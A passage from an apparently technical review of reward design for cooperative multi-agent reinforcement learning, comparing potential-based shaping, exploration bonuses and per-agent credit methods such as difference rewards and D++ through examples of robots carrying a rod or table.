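The shaping can still mislead a team early in training, because Φ affects when the rewards arrive. When the team is just in front of the doorway with a crosswise rod, it has three cells and four turns to go, so Φ is −7. If it drives on and jams, the episode ends, Φ rises to 0 and the team receives 7 at once. Turning and delivering earns the same amount in instalments, plus the delivery reward. A team that has not yet learned what follows a turn may well prefer to jam.

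A better potential avoids this. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, repeat a suggestion by Ng and colleagues to set Φ to the return that the best policy would earn from each state. With a delivery reward of 1 and γ = 0.8, Φ is 0.8⁶, or 0.26, just in front of the doorway, where seven moves remain. A turning move then earns exactly 0, and jamming brings an immediate penalty of 0.26. The team would not need to look more than one step ahead, because every correct move earns 0 and every wrong one is penalised at once.

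Designers cannot usually calculate this potential in advance, so Lu and colleagues recommend looking for a good approximation.

### A base reward that is already wrong

Potential-based shaping keeps the ranking of policies, so it also preserves any mistake in that ranking. If the designer adds the potential that counts cells and turns to the plain progress reward at γ = 0.75, the return from jamming rises from 2.31 to 11.31 and the return from the best delivery from 2.16 to 11.16. The team may learn faster, but the best policy is still to jam the rod, whatever Φ the designer chooses.

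The designer has to change the base reward instead, either by adding a large enough delivery bonus or by making delivery the only base reward and adding distance through Φ, as Tan and colleagues did with their measure of progress. The same information about distance can produce a misspecified reward or a harmless one, depending on how the designer adds it.

This also limits how useful the proof is to the designers of the table-carrying and load-sharing rewards. They reward agents at every step for being in a good position, and these rewards do not have the form F. If the designers converted them to that form, agents could no longer gain extra reward by lingering, but the base reward alone would then have to rank every outcome correctly.

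### Shaping a team

The result also holds for teams. Lu and colleagues prove it for games in which each agent may have its own reward and its own potential. Write Qᵢ for the return that agent i can expect after the agents choose actions a₁ to aₙ in state s and then follow their equilibrium policies. With shaping, this becomes

Qᵢ′(s, a₁, …, aₙ) = Qᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ) − Φᵢ(s)

The subtracted amount is the same for every combination of actions, so an agent that could not gain by changing its policy before shaping still cannot gain afterwards. Every equilibrium therefore remains an equilibrium. Shaping also creates no new equilibria, because the same argument works in reverse.

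Lu and colleagues also prove that, for any added reward of another form that depends on the states before and after a step, they can construct a game in which it changes the equilibrium. In their example, one agent can go from a first state to a third either directly or through a second. The direct route is slightly better under the original reward, but the added reward makes the indirect route better. A bonus of another form may still be harmless in a particular task.

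Potential-based shaping preserves every equilibrium, including bad ones such as the one in which the two robots never lift their table. It can still affect whether the robots end up in that equilibrium. If they first have to walk to the ends of the table, a potential that is higher when they stand there will bring them together where they can discover lifting, whereas one that is higher when they stay away from the table will make that discovery less likely.

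Devlin explains this effect by extending an earlier proof about single agents. An agent that uses Q-learning with a fixed potential behaves exactly like an unshaped agent whose initial estimate for every action in state s is higher by Φ(s). A single agent that explores enough will eventually correct these estimates. In a team, each agent's early choices alter what its partners experience and learn, so the team may settle into an equilibrium before its agents have corrected their estimates. According to Devlin, that equilibrium can be better or worse than the one the team would have reached without shaping, depending on how good the potential is.

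### Plans that conflict

Devlin and Kudenko (2016) tested how much the agents' potentials need to agree in *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Two agents had to collect six flags from a set of rooms and then go to a goal. Each knew only its own location and the flags it had picked up. When both reached the goal, each received 100 for every flag the team collected, discounted for the time taken. Devlin and Kudenko gave each agent a plan and based its potential on how many steps of the plan it had completed. An agent that left its plan kept the potential of the last step it had reached. Devlin's thesis proves that the guarantee still holds when potentials change over time in this way.

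Some pairs of agents received a joint plan that divided the six flags between them, and these pairs consistently learned to collect them all. In other pairs, each agent had its own plan to collect all six flags. These plans could not both succeed, because an agent that found a flag missing could not complete the next step and received no more shaping rewards. Typically, one agent gave up its plan and went straight to the goal while the other collected everything. The team still found all the flags but took longer, so its discounted reward was lower than with a joint plan.

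Even so, the pairs with conflicting plans did significantly better than pairs with no shaping. Devlin and Kudenko conclude that some knowledge is better than none, however many conflicts it contains. That may not hold when two agents have to move an object together. A flag collector can do its partner's share of the work, but neither robot carrying the rod can complete the task alone. The rod's two ends also have to turn together, so if each robot's plan sent its own end through the doorway first, the two would try to turn the rod in opposite directions.

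Devlin and Kudenko tried several ways of reducing the harm from conflicts. Making the agents compete for flags got the idle agent working again, but both agents then left for the goal after collecting a few flags, so the team no longer collected all six. Setting the agents' initial estimates very high made them explore more and often find a better division of labour, but this was so slow that the researchers could complete only one training run with 12 flags. Agents also learned faster when their plans had fewer flags in common. But writing such plans requires dividing up the flags beforehand, and Devlin and Kudenko had introduced individual plans for agents that could not coordinate in advance.

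## The view that only the goal should be rewarded and the search improved

A designer has to know a lot about how to do a task to write a good potential or joint plan for it. Some researchers would rather keep that knowledge out of the reward, so they would reward a team only for reaching the goal and improve how it searches for a way to reach it.

Sutton and Barto give the classic statement of this position in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. They argue that designers should use the reward to tell the agent what they want, not how to achieve it. For example, a chess program should be rewarded only for winning. If it were also rewarded for capturing pieces, it might learn to capture them and lose the game. Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, add that detailed rewards can confine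 agents to solutions people already know. They propose that the user specify one outcome and leave the agents free to reach it in ways nobody had thought of.

There is also a practical argument for rewarding only the goal, since it is easy to check whether a sofa has left the room but hard to work out how many moves remain. And if the rod team fails when rewarded only for delivery, with no time penalty, that is a learning failure, so better search is the natural remedy.

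### Why teams rarely reach the goal by chance

An agent that chooses at random among five actions has a 1 in 625 (1/5⁴) chance of making a specific sequence of four moves. Two such agents have 25 joint actions at each step, so their chance of making a specific sequence of four joint moves is 1 in 390,625 (1/25⁴). At one attempt per second, the single agent would need about ten minutes on average and the pair about four and a half days.

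The rod task is much harder. Suppose each robot has four actions and each of the nine moves in a delivery requires one particular pair of actions. The team can make its four turns and first two forward moves in 15 different orders, but random driving would still complete a nine-move delivery only about once in 4.6 billion attempts.

Counting sequences can exaggerate the difficulty, because longer routes may also succeed. But the number of possible arrangements grows quickly too as agents are added. In Push-Box, two agents and a heavy box share a 15 by 15 grid. Each of the three can occupy any of 225 cells, which makes about 11.4 million arrangements. A third agent would raise the number to about 2.6 billion.

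### Searching one part of the scene at a time

The reward in Push-Box depends only on where the box is, and the box has just 225 possible positions. CMAE, the 2021 method from *Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, exploits this kind of structure. It trains one set of policies to explore and another, the target policies, to do the task. The exploration works as follows:

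1. CMAE counts how often each value of each part of the state has occurred, such as each horizontal position of the box.
2. It tends to pick a part whose counts are uneven, a sign that the team has neglected some of its values.
3. From a sample of remembered states, it chooses the one in which that part has its rarest value. This becomes a shared goal for all the agents.
4. The exploration policies earn a bonus for reaching the shared goal.
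5. Every so often, CMAE adds combinations of parts, such as the box's horizontal and vertical positions together.

The exploration policies choose a share of the actions, and that share falls to zero during training. The target policies learn from all the agents' experience, using only the task's own reward.

A shared goal also prevents wasted effort. Two agents with five actions each can try all 25 joint actions in 25 steps if they work through them deliberately, but they need about 95 steps on average if they choose at random.

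The table compares CMAE with an ordinary learner, which explores by occasionally acting at random. The first two tasks take place on grids, use Q-learning, and are scored by average reward per episode. The other three are small battles from the video game StarCraft II, in which each agent controls one unit. These are scored by win rate, and the ordinary learner is QMIX, a widely used method for training teams.

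| Task | Ordinary learner, terminal reward | CMAE, terminal reward | Ordinary learner, intermediate rewards | CMAE, intermediate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-Box | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 1.38 |
| Pass | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 5.00 |
| Three marines against three | 0% | 47.7% | 97.9% | 98.7% |
| Two marines against one zealot | 0% | 44.3% | 97.1% | 98.2% |
| Three stalkers against five zealots | 0% | 0% | 75.0% | 81.3% |

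With only a terminal reward, CMAE solved Push-Box and Pass every time within 3 million steps. Q-learning with a bonus for new states solved neither task in that time, nor did two earlier methods that encourage agents to influence one another. Those two methods eventually reached an 80% success rate in Push-Box, but they took 307 million and 160 million steps, compared with 2.3 million for CMAE. Since the reward was the same, the failures were in learning, and better search fixed them.

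The results with intermediate rewards give less support for relying on search. In Push-Box, the agents also earned a progress reward of 0.1 for each of up to six regions that the box reached on its way to the wall. If reaching the wall still earned 1, the maximum was 1.6, and plain Q-learning came close to it, scoring slightly more than CMAE. A simple progress reward was enough because the box did not have to go round anything.

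In Pass, the added rewards applied only once the door was open, so they did nothing to encourage the first agent to step on the switch. Q-learning with these rewards still scored far below CMAE.

All the methods tested failed to win the last battle when the only reward came at the end. The only way to win that the paper describes is to scatter the enemies and then fight them one at a time. When the team also gained reward for damaging enemies and lost it for taking damage, even the ordinary learner won 75% of the time, with no reward for the scattering itself. In this case, rewarding progress let the learner learn a preparatory move that search alone had not found.

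### Rewarding new combinations

Another approach is to reward agents for reaching unfamiliar situations. But if each agent explores only what it can see, the team may miss important combinations of the agents' situations. For example, if two agents move along separate lines with 40 positions each, each agent can visit all 40 of its own positions while the pair has tried only a small fraction of the 1,600 combinations.

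*Joint Intrinsic Motivation for Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Toquebiau, Benamar and colleagues, 2024) measures novelty for the whole team. Its method, JIM, combines all the agents' observations. A neural network with fixed random weights converts the combined observations into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. The predictions are poor for unfamiliar combinations of observations and improve with repetition, so JIM uses the prediction error to measure novelty.

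The team earns a bonus when it moves to a more novel combination than the one it is in. JIM multiplies this bonus by a second measure, which is larger when the new combination differs from those already seen in the same episode. The total reward is

task reward + β × novelty bonus

where β is a weight chosen by the designer. As the prediction error shrinks, the bonus fades and the task reward takes over.

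Toquebiau and colleagues tested JIM with QMIX on a task with two lines of this kind. A small group of combinations near one corner earned up to 12, while a broad slope led towards the opposite corner, where the reward was 0. In the hardest version, QMIX alone found no positive reward in any of 15 runs. Novelty measured separately for each agent helped, but joint novelty worked better. In a version with four agents, JIM found the best solution in 8 of 11 runs, QMIX alone in 2 and separate novelty in none.

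A second task had two agents and several coloured landmarks. The team earned 10 per step if both agents stood on red, 2 if both stood on blue and 1 if both stood on yellow. A single agent on blue or yellow earned 0.5. QMIX alone almost always settled on blue. With separate novelty rewards for each agent, the agents found red in 2 of 11 runs. With JIM, which rewards joint novelty, they found it in more than half. The remaining JIM runs settled on blue, so joint novelty made that outcome less likely but did not prevent it.

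The researchers also tried a box-pushing task with a reward of 100 for delivery and a penalty of 1 per step. QMIX alone performed very poorly, while both kinds of novelty bonus worked about equally well. One agent could push this box without help, so exploring combinations had little to add. The result is good evidence that active exploration can overcome a sparse reward, but not that it can teach agents to move a load together.

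### How a novelty bonus differs from shaping

A novelty bonus is itself an added reward, so a team trained with one does not learn from the goal alone. One difference is that a shaping reward for alignment reflects the designer's belief that the rod should be turned, while a novelty bonus requires no such belief. The bonus rewards the first few turns of the rod, but it also rewards driving into a corner for the first time.

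A novelty bonus is also meant to disappear. Until it does, it can change which policy is best, which potential-based shaping does not do. Suppose that delivering the rod earns 1, γ is 0.99 and the team receives an additional 0.02 for every step into a new situation. Delivering in nine steps returns 1.10, including the bonuses, while wandering through new situations for 100 steps without delivering the rod returns 1.27. Delivery is better only once the bonus falls below about 0.017 per step.

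CMAE largely avoids this conflict because its bonus trains only the exploration policies. JIM adds the bonus to the reward that the final policies learn from, so its success depends heavily on choosing a suitable β and on the bonus fading soon enough.

### Exploring without losing ground

The choice of the weight β can determine whether a team succeeds. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, tested different values of β in a task where two groups of four agents had to pass through a narrow corridor from opposite ends. The agents explored effectively when β was 0.1, but results were worse at 0.02 and at 1.

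Their alternative, EFXplorer, has no such weight. It seeks as much novelty as possible on condition that the team does at least as well at its task as it did before. To enforce this, it uses the epigraph form, a standard technique in optimisation for turning a problem with a constraint into one of increasing the smaller of two margins. After each action, the method estimates two quantities:

- **Task advantage.** This is how much better the action is for the task than what the previous policy would be expected to achieve, counting later rewards.
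- **Novelty surplus.** This is how much novelty the agent can expect to collect from then on, minus what remains of its *exploration budget*, a target amount of novelty.

The agent learns from whichever is smaller, so a large amount of novelty cannot make up for an action that harms the team's prospects. After each round of training, EFXplorer selects the episode with the most novelty among those that scored above a running standard for the task. It then moves the agents' budgets towards the amounts collected in that episode.

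This arrangement allows preparatory moves because the task advantage includes later rewards. Son and colleagues examined moments when an action seemed bad one step ahead but good over a longer period, as turning the rod would. After 6 million training steps in a transport task, the novelty signal guided learning at 80% of these moments, compared with 21% when the budgets were fixed.

In that task, four agents push a package too heavy for one agent to move effectively. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is a reference level, the full method scored 0.76 after 6 million steps, while the version with fixed budgets scored 0.16. After 9 million steps, the scores were 1.07 and 0.80. Adjusting the budgets made learning much faster, though the gap narrowed with more training.

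The transport task rewards every reduction in the package's distance from its target, so it does not test whether a team can learn from a reward for delivery alone. It does show that better exploration can help when the progress reward stays the same. The corridor task also rewards progress, but the direct route causes jams at the entrance. Son and colleagues observed agents making short detours to avoid collisions, even though this lowered their immediate task reward.

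EFXplorer's advantage over a simple weighted bonus varied widely between tasks. In a StarCraft-style battle of five marines against six, EFXplorer scored 0.80 after 20 million steps and won 60% of the time, while two versions with a weighted bonus stayed near 0.30. In two other tasks, the final scores, averaged over five weights, were almost identical, and EFXplorer learned only slightly faster. EFXplorer also took about 1.7 times as long to train as the standard method it builds on.

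These experiments do not settle whether novelty should be measured jointly or separately for each agent. Toquebiau and colleagues found that joint novelty worked better, but Son and colleagues found the opposite with EFXplorer, which estimates how long an agent would take to reach its present state from those it visited earlier in the episode. They attribute the team-wide estimate's worse performance to the difficulty of estimating these times for so many combinations of agents' states. A joint measure can recognise a new combination, but it may need far more experience to do so accurately.

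### Learning from failed attempts

Nimonkar and colleagues add no novelty bonus at all. Their method, Independent Contrastive Reinforcement Learning (ICRL), lets a team learn from episodes in which it never reaches the goal. The designer specifies a goal and the part of the situation that matters for it. In a StarCraft battle, this is the enemies' total health, and the goal is zero. Training then repeats four steps:

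1. The agents play an episode while trying to reach the specified goal.
2. The method takes one agent's observation and action from some moment, along with the outcome that the whole team had reached at a randomly chosen later moment. It treats that outcome as if it had been the goal.
3. Two neural networks convert the observation and action, and the outcome, into points in the same space. Training moves these points closer together if the outcome really followed the action, and further apart if the outcome came from elsewhere in the data.
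4. Each agent learns to choose actions whose points lie close to that of the goal it is pursuing.

An action's score is the negative of the distance between its point and the goal's point. After successful training, a higher score means the team is likely to reach the goal sooner or more often. An attempt that leaves the rod stuck at the doorway would still teach the robots how to bring it that far. But no failed attempt would include an example of getting outside, so the robots would have to generalise from places the rod had reached to places it had not.

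The researchers tested ICRL in five battles from SMAX, a faster simulator modelled on the StarCraft benchmark. The methods it was compared with received a reward of 1 for a win and nothing otherwise. They included IPPO and MAPPO, two versions of PPO for teams. In a battle of three marines against three, ICRL won about three times as often as MAPPO, while IPPO never won. In the other four battles, only ICRL ever won. One of these was three stalkers against five zealots, which no method with a terminal reward had won in the 2021 tests. The two sets of tests used different simulators, so their results are not directly comparable.

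In another comparison, ICRL won 60% of its battles after 5 million steps. MASER and LAGMA, which are designed to divide tasks into smaller goals, won almost none. Their original tests had used extra rewards for defeating individual enemies and penalties for lost health.

The agents' behaviour changed well before their first win. At first they ran away until they hit the edge of the map, and later they learned to stand still and shoot. By 2 million steps, they had tried several distinct strategies without winning. By 4 million, they were concentrating their fire and retreating between shots. IPPO's agents continued to act more or less at random. Nimonkar and colleagues suspect that learning how actions lead to outcomes directs the team's exploration, but their evidence for this is largely observational.

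The comparison may also favour ICRL, because enemy health falls gradually during a battle and the method can learn which actions lower the total long before it ever reaches zero. The other methods learned only from wins. The designer did not write a progress reward, but supplied some of the same information by choosing enemy health as the relevant quantity. Nimonkar and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks are hard to express as goals and that two descriptions of the same goal can lead to somewhat different learning.

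They also divided control of a simulated four-legged robot among four agents, one for each leg. The goal was a position up to 10 metres from the centre of the area, and the team succeeded whenever the robot was within half a metre of it. ICRL reached the goals consistently, while IPPO made no progress. Across several robots, dividing control among agents led to faster learning in two tasks than using a single agent. Nimonkar and colleagues suggest that each agent has less to search when it controls only one limb.

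That is consistent with the arithmetic for random joint moves, which applies only when one exact sequence works. A leg can often help a robot move forward even when the other legs move imperfectly. But if two robots have to lift a table together, neither gains anything by lifting alone. ICRL evaluates each agent's action by what usually follows given its partners' behaviour, so the agents may learn little about lifting until their partners lift often enough.

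### How closely the tests resemble carrying a load

Most of these experiments involve battles, landmarks or movement through doors. Push-Box requires cooperation, but the box has no orientation and can go straight to a wall. Son and colleagues also had four agents balance a package on a movable rod while raising it to a target. A fall reduced the team's reward by 10, which penalized careless exploration. The agents had to keep the rod steady, but did not have to turn it to fit through a gap.

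CMAE might suit the rod task, because its experiments searched combinations of up to three parts of the state, and the rod's position and angle make up three parts. In larger problems, the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. CMAE also searched only these small combinations in the StarCraft battles. With three marines, it won 47.7% of the time, though this rate varied greatly between runs. When it searched the full state instead, the rate fell to 9.4%.

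The Pass task comes closest to testing whether agents learn a preparatory move when only the goal is rewarded. Agents trained with CMAE learned to hold the door open for each other without being rewarded for it. But the agents in Pass carry nothing and an early mistake only delays them, whereas agents carrying a rod fail the attempt if they drive it crosswise into the doorway.

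## The view that each agent should be paid for its own contribution

When a team shares one reward for reaching the goal, the agents cannot tell from it which of them contributed. In Pass, an agent that held the door open receives the same reward as one that wandered through by luck. Researchers who see credit assignment as the main obstacle to coordination would therefore replace the shared reward with individual ones.

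### Learning from a shared total

Suppose ten robots each have one box to deliver. The team earns a reward of 1 for each box delivered, and every robot receives the whole total. Nine of the robots are still learning, and each delivers its box half the time. The tenth compares an episode in which it delivered its box with one in which it stood still.

Delivering adds 1 to the team's total, but chance variation in the other nine robots' results often has a larger effect. If we compare an episode in which the tenth robot delivers with one in which it stands still, the total is higher in the second about 24% of the time and equal about 17% of the time. Delivering is better on average, but the robot needs many episodes to learn this. Meanwhile, it still receives a reward of about 4.5 per episode when it does nothing.

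An agent that leaves the work to its partners but shares in the reward is *free-riding*, like the flag collector that left all the flags to its partner in Devlin and Kudenko's experiment. For the ten robots, free-riding is a learning failure, because an idle robot lowers its own return along with everyone else's. It would instead result from reward misspecification if each robot received a tenth of the total reward and a penalty of 0.2 for the energy it used to deliver a box. A robot would then gain 0.1 and lose 0.2 with each delivery, so every robot would do best by standing still, although the team would gain 0.8 from each delivery.

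### Rewarding each agent's own progress

Rewarding each robot for its own box solves the problem because the boxes are separate. This doesn't work for two robots carrying one rod, because they produce one shared result.

The designer could instead reward each robot for how far it moves towards the exit. The rod is 2 units long, so when it turns about its middle from crosswise to end-on, one robot finishes 1 unit closer to the exit and the other 1 unit farther away. The first robot therefore receives a reward of +1 and the second −1 for the same joint manoeuvre.

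The fine can change what the second robot prefers. Suppose the team drives two cells, turns in front of the doorway and drives out, and each of the four turning moves takes one robot a quarter of a cell forward and the other a quarter back. At γ = 0.90, the returns are:

| | Shared progress reward | Robot that leads | Robot that trails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge ahead and jam | 2.71 | 2.71 | 2.71 |
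| Turn at the doorway | 3.34 | 4.04 | 2.64 |

Under the shared reward, turning is clearly better. Under individual rewards, the trailing robot earns more by jamming the rod, so each robot benefits from turning only if it leads. If both try to lead, they drive the rod straight into the door frame. The conflict disappears at γ = 0.99, where even the trailing robot earns more by turning (3.82) than by jamming (2.97). It also disappears if the designer adds the two rewards together, but that restores the shared reward.

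### The difference reward

A better measure of an agent's contribution is how much worse the team would have done without it. Zerbel and Tumer (2020), in *The Power of Suggestion*, write this *difference reward* as

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ ∪ cᵢ)

Here z describes what all the agents did, and G(z) is the team's result. In the second term, the designer replaces agent i's behaviour with a default cᵢ, usually doing nothing, and leaves the other agents' behaviour unchanged. A robot that delivers one of the ten boxes therefore receives a reward of 1 and an idle robot receives 0, whatever the others do.

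The difference reward also keeps each agent's interests in line with the team's. Agent i cannot affect the second term, because that term leaves out what agent i did. If the agent changes its behaviour while the others keep theirs, Dᵢ and G change by the same amount. The shared reward and difference rewards therefore have the same equilibria. The proof for potential-based shaping works in the same way. For difference rewards, the argument applies when D compares whole episodes. If the designer calculates D separately at each step, an agent's early actions can change the situation for later comparisons.

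Like potential-based shaping, difference rewards preserve bad equilibria. The two robots that can lift a table or do nothing would receive:

| | Shared reward | D for robot A | D for robot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both lift | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Only A lifts | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Neither lifts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A lifts and the table tips, the shared reward penalises both robots, while the difference reward penalises only A, which tipped it. But A was doing what the team needs, and the penalty makes it less likely to try again. Under either reward, lifting raises a robot's expected reward only if its partner lifts more than one time in twelve, so more accurate credit does not help the robots start lifting at the same moment.

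### Loads that need every carrier

Now suppose that a lone lifter does no harm, and that two agents earn a shared reward of 10 for delivering a load that neither can move alone. The agent that gets into position first has D = 0, since the team earns nothing with or without it. Once its partner arrives and they deliver the load, removing either agent would reduce the reward from 10 to 0, so each has D = 10. In every case, D equals the shared reward.

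This is a serious limitation for the rod task. The team cannot deliver the rod if either robot is missing, so when only delivery is rewarded, the difference reward gives both robots full credit for every delivery. A robot that pulled the wrong way for half the episode receives as much as its partner. Comparing the team with and without an agent can identify an agent that contributed nothing, but it cannot distinguish between two indispensable agents or identify the useful turning moves.

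Researchers call tasks of this kind *tightly coupled*. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) defines them as tasks that give a reward only when some minimum number of agents act together. Zerbel and Tumer give the example of a large table that takes at least three agents to move. An agent that tries to lift the table before the others have discovered lifting gets no reward, so it learns nothing from doing the right thing. According to *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems* (Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer, 2019), difference rewards work extremely well in loosely coupled tasks such as the ten boxes, but struggle in tightly coupled ones because agents so rarely receive any reward.

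The difference reward also gives odd results when there are more carriers than needed. If three robots deliver a table that needs only two, removing any one of them changes nothing, so all three have D = 0. The *Shapley value*, a game-theory method for dividing a joint result, avoids this. It is calculated by adding the agents to the team one at a time, measuring how much each one improves the result, and averaging over every possible order. The second robot to join makes delivery possible, and each of the three is second in a third of the orders, so each receives 3.33. *Shapley Meets DCOP* (Wang, Che and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to teams of planning and learning agents. The Shapley value still gives nothing to a robot that waits at the table alone.

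### Rewards for agents whose partners have not arrived

Rahmattalabi, Chung and colleagues (2016), in *D++*, extended the difference reward to cover the agent that arrives first. In place of the question of what the team would lose without the agent, they ask what it would gain from additional copies of it. With n copies, the reward is

D⁺⁺ᵢ(n) = [G(z with n copies of agent i) − G(z)] / n

Suppose three robots must be in place to move a table, and moving it earns 10. For a robot that is there alone, one copy changes nothing, but two copies would complete the team. Its reward is therefore 10 / 2:

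| Robots in place | Team's reward | Copies needed | Reward for each robot in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Dividing by n makes the reward larger as the real team nears completion. Once all three are in place, further copies add nothing and D⁺⁺ drops to 0, so the method switches to the ordinary difference reward. The procedure for each agent is:

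1. Calculate the ordinary difference reward.
2. Calculate D⁺⁺ with enough copies to make up a full team.
3. If D⁺⁺ is no larger than the difference reward, use the difference reward.
4. Otherwise, add copies one at a time until the reward increases, and use that value.

Rahmattalabi and colleagues tested D⁺⁺ with simulated rovers that had to observe points of interest on a plane. In one version, 12 rovers shared 10 points, and the team earned a reward only when three rovers observed the same point together. Another version required six. Teams trained with D⁺⁺ outperformed teams trained with either the shared reward or the difference reward, so rewarding agents for being in place early did help them discover a joint action in these experiments.

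The designer does not have to specify positions or formations the way Lionar and Lee did for their table carriers. But the method needs a simulator or formula that can calculate what result the team would get if it included robots that do not exist.

### Waiting for partners who never come

D⁺⁺ lacks the guarantee that the ordinary difference reward has. Suppose each of three robots can either carry its own parcel, which earns the team 4, or help move a table, which takes all three robots and earns the team 10. The best plan is to carry the three parcels and earn 12. Under the difference reward, the first robot to leave its parcel for the table loses 4 and gains nothing. Under D⁺⁺ it earns 5 at the table, so it goes. The second and third robots then each earn 10 by joining it. The additional reward therefore leads the team to a plan that earns 10 instead of 12.

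The robots end up together, but in a larger space each could wait at a different table. Zerbel and Tumer discuss agents that must surround a building, with one agent on each side. An agent beside a hexagonal building needs five partners, and one beside a triangular building needs two. D⁺⁺ rewards both agents for waiting, although five partners are much less likely to turn up. If the buildings are worth the same, dividing by n favours the triangle, because waiting there earns half the building's value and waiting at the hexagon earns a fifth. But if the hexagon is worth three times as much, waiting there earns more.

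Zerbel and Tumer let an outside supervisor suggest the imagined partners. For the hexagon, the supervisor suggests partners that do nothing, which reduces the reward to zero. For the triangle, it suggests partners that complete the team. Teams with these suggestions learned to coordinate more reliably than teams without them, but someone had to know in advance which joint actions were worth learning.

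Copies are also unsuitable when partners have different jobs. Dixit and colleagues used rovers of several types and points that only particular combinations of types could observe. Ordinary D⁺⁺ failed because copies of a rover are all the same type. Rahmattalabi and colleagues had reported good results with mixed teams, and the results may differ because the two groups chose the imagined partners differently. Dixit and colleagues had each agent track which types of imagined partner had led to a reward and choose those types more often. This method outperformed choosing types at random by over 40% and still worked with up to 15 types.

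The rod task has the same problem, even though its robots are identical. Hypothetical copies of an agent work for lifting, where every agent does the same thing, but turning the rod requires one robot to drive forward while the other backs up. If D⁺⁺ adds a hypothetical second robot that copies the first, both ends move forward and the rod stays crosswise.

For the rover task, Klinkhammer, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Learning in Complex Domains*, instead trained separate policies for approaching points of interest and for joining other rovers, each with its own reward. An agent then followed whichever policy was more likely to increase the team's reward at that moment. For example, if one teammate is already waiting at a point that needs two rovers, the agent should go to the point. If a teammate is nearby but the points are empty, going to a point alone brings no reward. The agents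 learned to coordinate in cases where a single reward had failed, but the designers had to decide beforehand that joining others was a useful step.

### Estimating each agent's contribution

Outside a simulator, nobody can rerun an episode with one robot missing. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2018) also points out that it is often unclear what default action to use. Its method, COMA, learns to estimate contributions instead. During training, a central component called a *critic* estimates the team's return for every combination of actions. COMA credits an agent with

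estimated return for what the agents did − average estimated return over the agent's possible actions

The average weights each action by how likely the agent was to choose it and keeps the partners' actions fixed. If robot B is lifting and robot A lifts half the time, the result is 10 when A lifts and −1 when it does nothing, so the average is 4.5. A then gets a credit of 5.5 for lifting and −5.5 for doing nothing. The accuracy of these credits depends on the critic, which has to learn from episodes in which the team may almost never have lifted anything.

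*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies the same subtraction to teams of language models. It takes the score of the team's joint answer and subtracts the score without one agent's contribution, so an agent that does not change the score receives no credit.

Other methods learn from the team's reward alone and divide up the credit internally. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) represents the team's expected return as a sum of one estimate per agent, so each agent can choose the action that maximises its own estimate. This assumes that the agents' contributions can be added together, which is not true when two robots turn a rod. The rod turns if one robot drives forward and the other backs up, whichever robot does which. When the partner acts at random, each action produces a turn half the time, so a sum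 of separate estimates gives both actions equal credit.

*COSAC* (2026) tested a game with the same structure. Two agents act one after the other, and the team receives 1 if their choices match and −1 if they do not. A model with a separate term for each agent explained 18% of the variation in rewards not used to fit it. Adding a term for the pair raised this to 64% and reduced the error in the second agent's credit by more than half. It also lowered a measure of the reward missed during training from 0.144 to 0.084. A competing method that does not use this form of credit scored 0.104, which was better than using separate terms alone. Pair terms are manageable with two robots, but a team of eight has 28 pairs and 56 groups of three.

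### Hidden gifts

An agent's useful action can be even harder to credit when its partner never sees it. Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, designed a task around such an action. Two agents move around a grid, each with its own locked door, but they have only one key between them. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both agents earn a further 1 when both doors are open. To earn the shared reward, the agent that uses the key first must drop it for its partner. Each agent sees only the nine cells around it, so an agent that finds the key cannot tell whether its partner left it there.

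Dropping the key is a preparatory move that does not reduce the agent's reward, because the agent has already opened its door. An agent that keeps the key finishes with 0.5, while one that drops it can finish with 1.5. Most of the methods used a discount factor of 0.99, at which a reward of 1 that arrives 100 steps later still adds 0.37 to the return. Agents that fail at this task have therefore failed to learn a behavior that the reward favors.

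Malenfant and Richards trained agents with nine methods, all of which gave the agents some memory. They ran each method ten times, with 32 parallel copies of the task and 10,000 episodes in each copy. With every method, the trained agents ended up opening both doors less often than agents that acted at random.

| Method | What happened to the key |
|---|---|
| Value decomposition (VDN), QMIX and QTRAN, which combine estimates for each agent | Agents stopped dropping it and either held it or avoided it |
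| MAVEN, which adds more systematic exploration | Agents stopped dropping it |
| MAPPO, and SAF, which lets agents communicate | Agents opened their own doors but almost never dropped it |
| COMA | Agents occasionally dropped it, but the team did not open both doors |
| IPPO | Agents continued to drop it, with slightly more success |
| Plain policy gradient | Agents rarely dropped it, with some success |

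A plain policy-gradient learner makes actions more likely when a high return follows them. The more elaborate methods often did worse. Agents trained with COMA or with methods that combine estimates became bad at opening their own doors. Malenfant and Richards suspect that because these agents learn from shared estimates, one agent's lack of reward obscures the other's success.

They then told each agent whether its door was open and whether it held the key, which did not help. Telling each agent what action it had just taken helped only those trained with plain policy gradients, which now opened both doors far more often than chance, while agents trained with COMA, MAPPO and QMIX still failed. Because the agents had memory, they could use this information to connect a reward with having dropped the key earlier.

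These results support this view's account of the problem more than its solution. The agents did have trouble working out which action had earned the reward, but COMA, which was designed to solve this problem, did not solve it. COMA's failure does not rule out an exact difference reward. When dropping the key leads to both doors opening, the agents' combined reward rises from 0.5 to 3, so the agent that dropped it would receive a credit of 2.5. But if its partner has not yet learned to use the key, the credit is 0, as it is for the first robot to reach a table.

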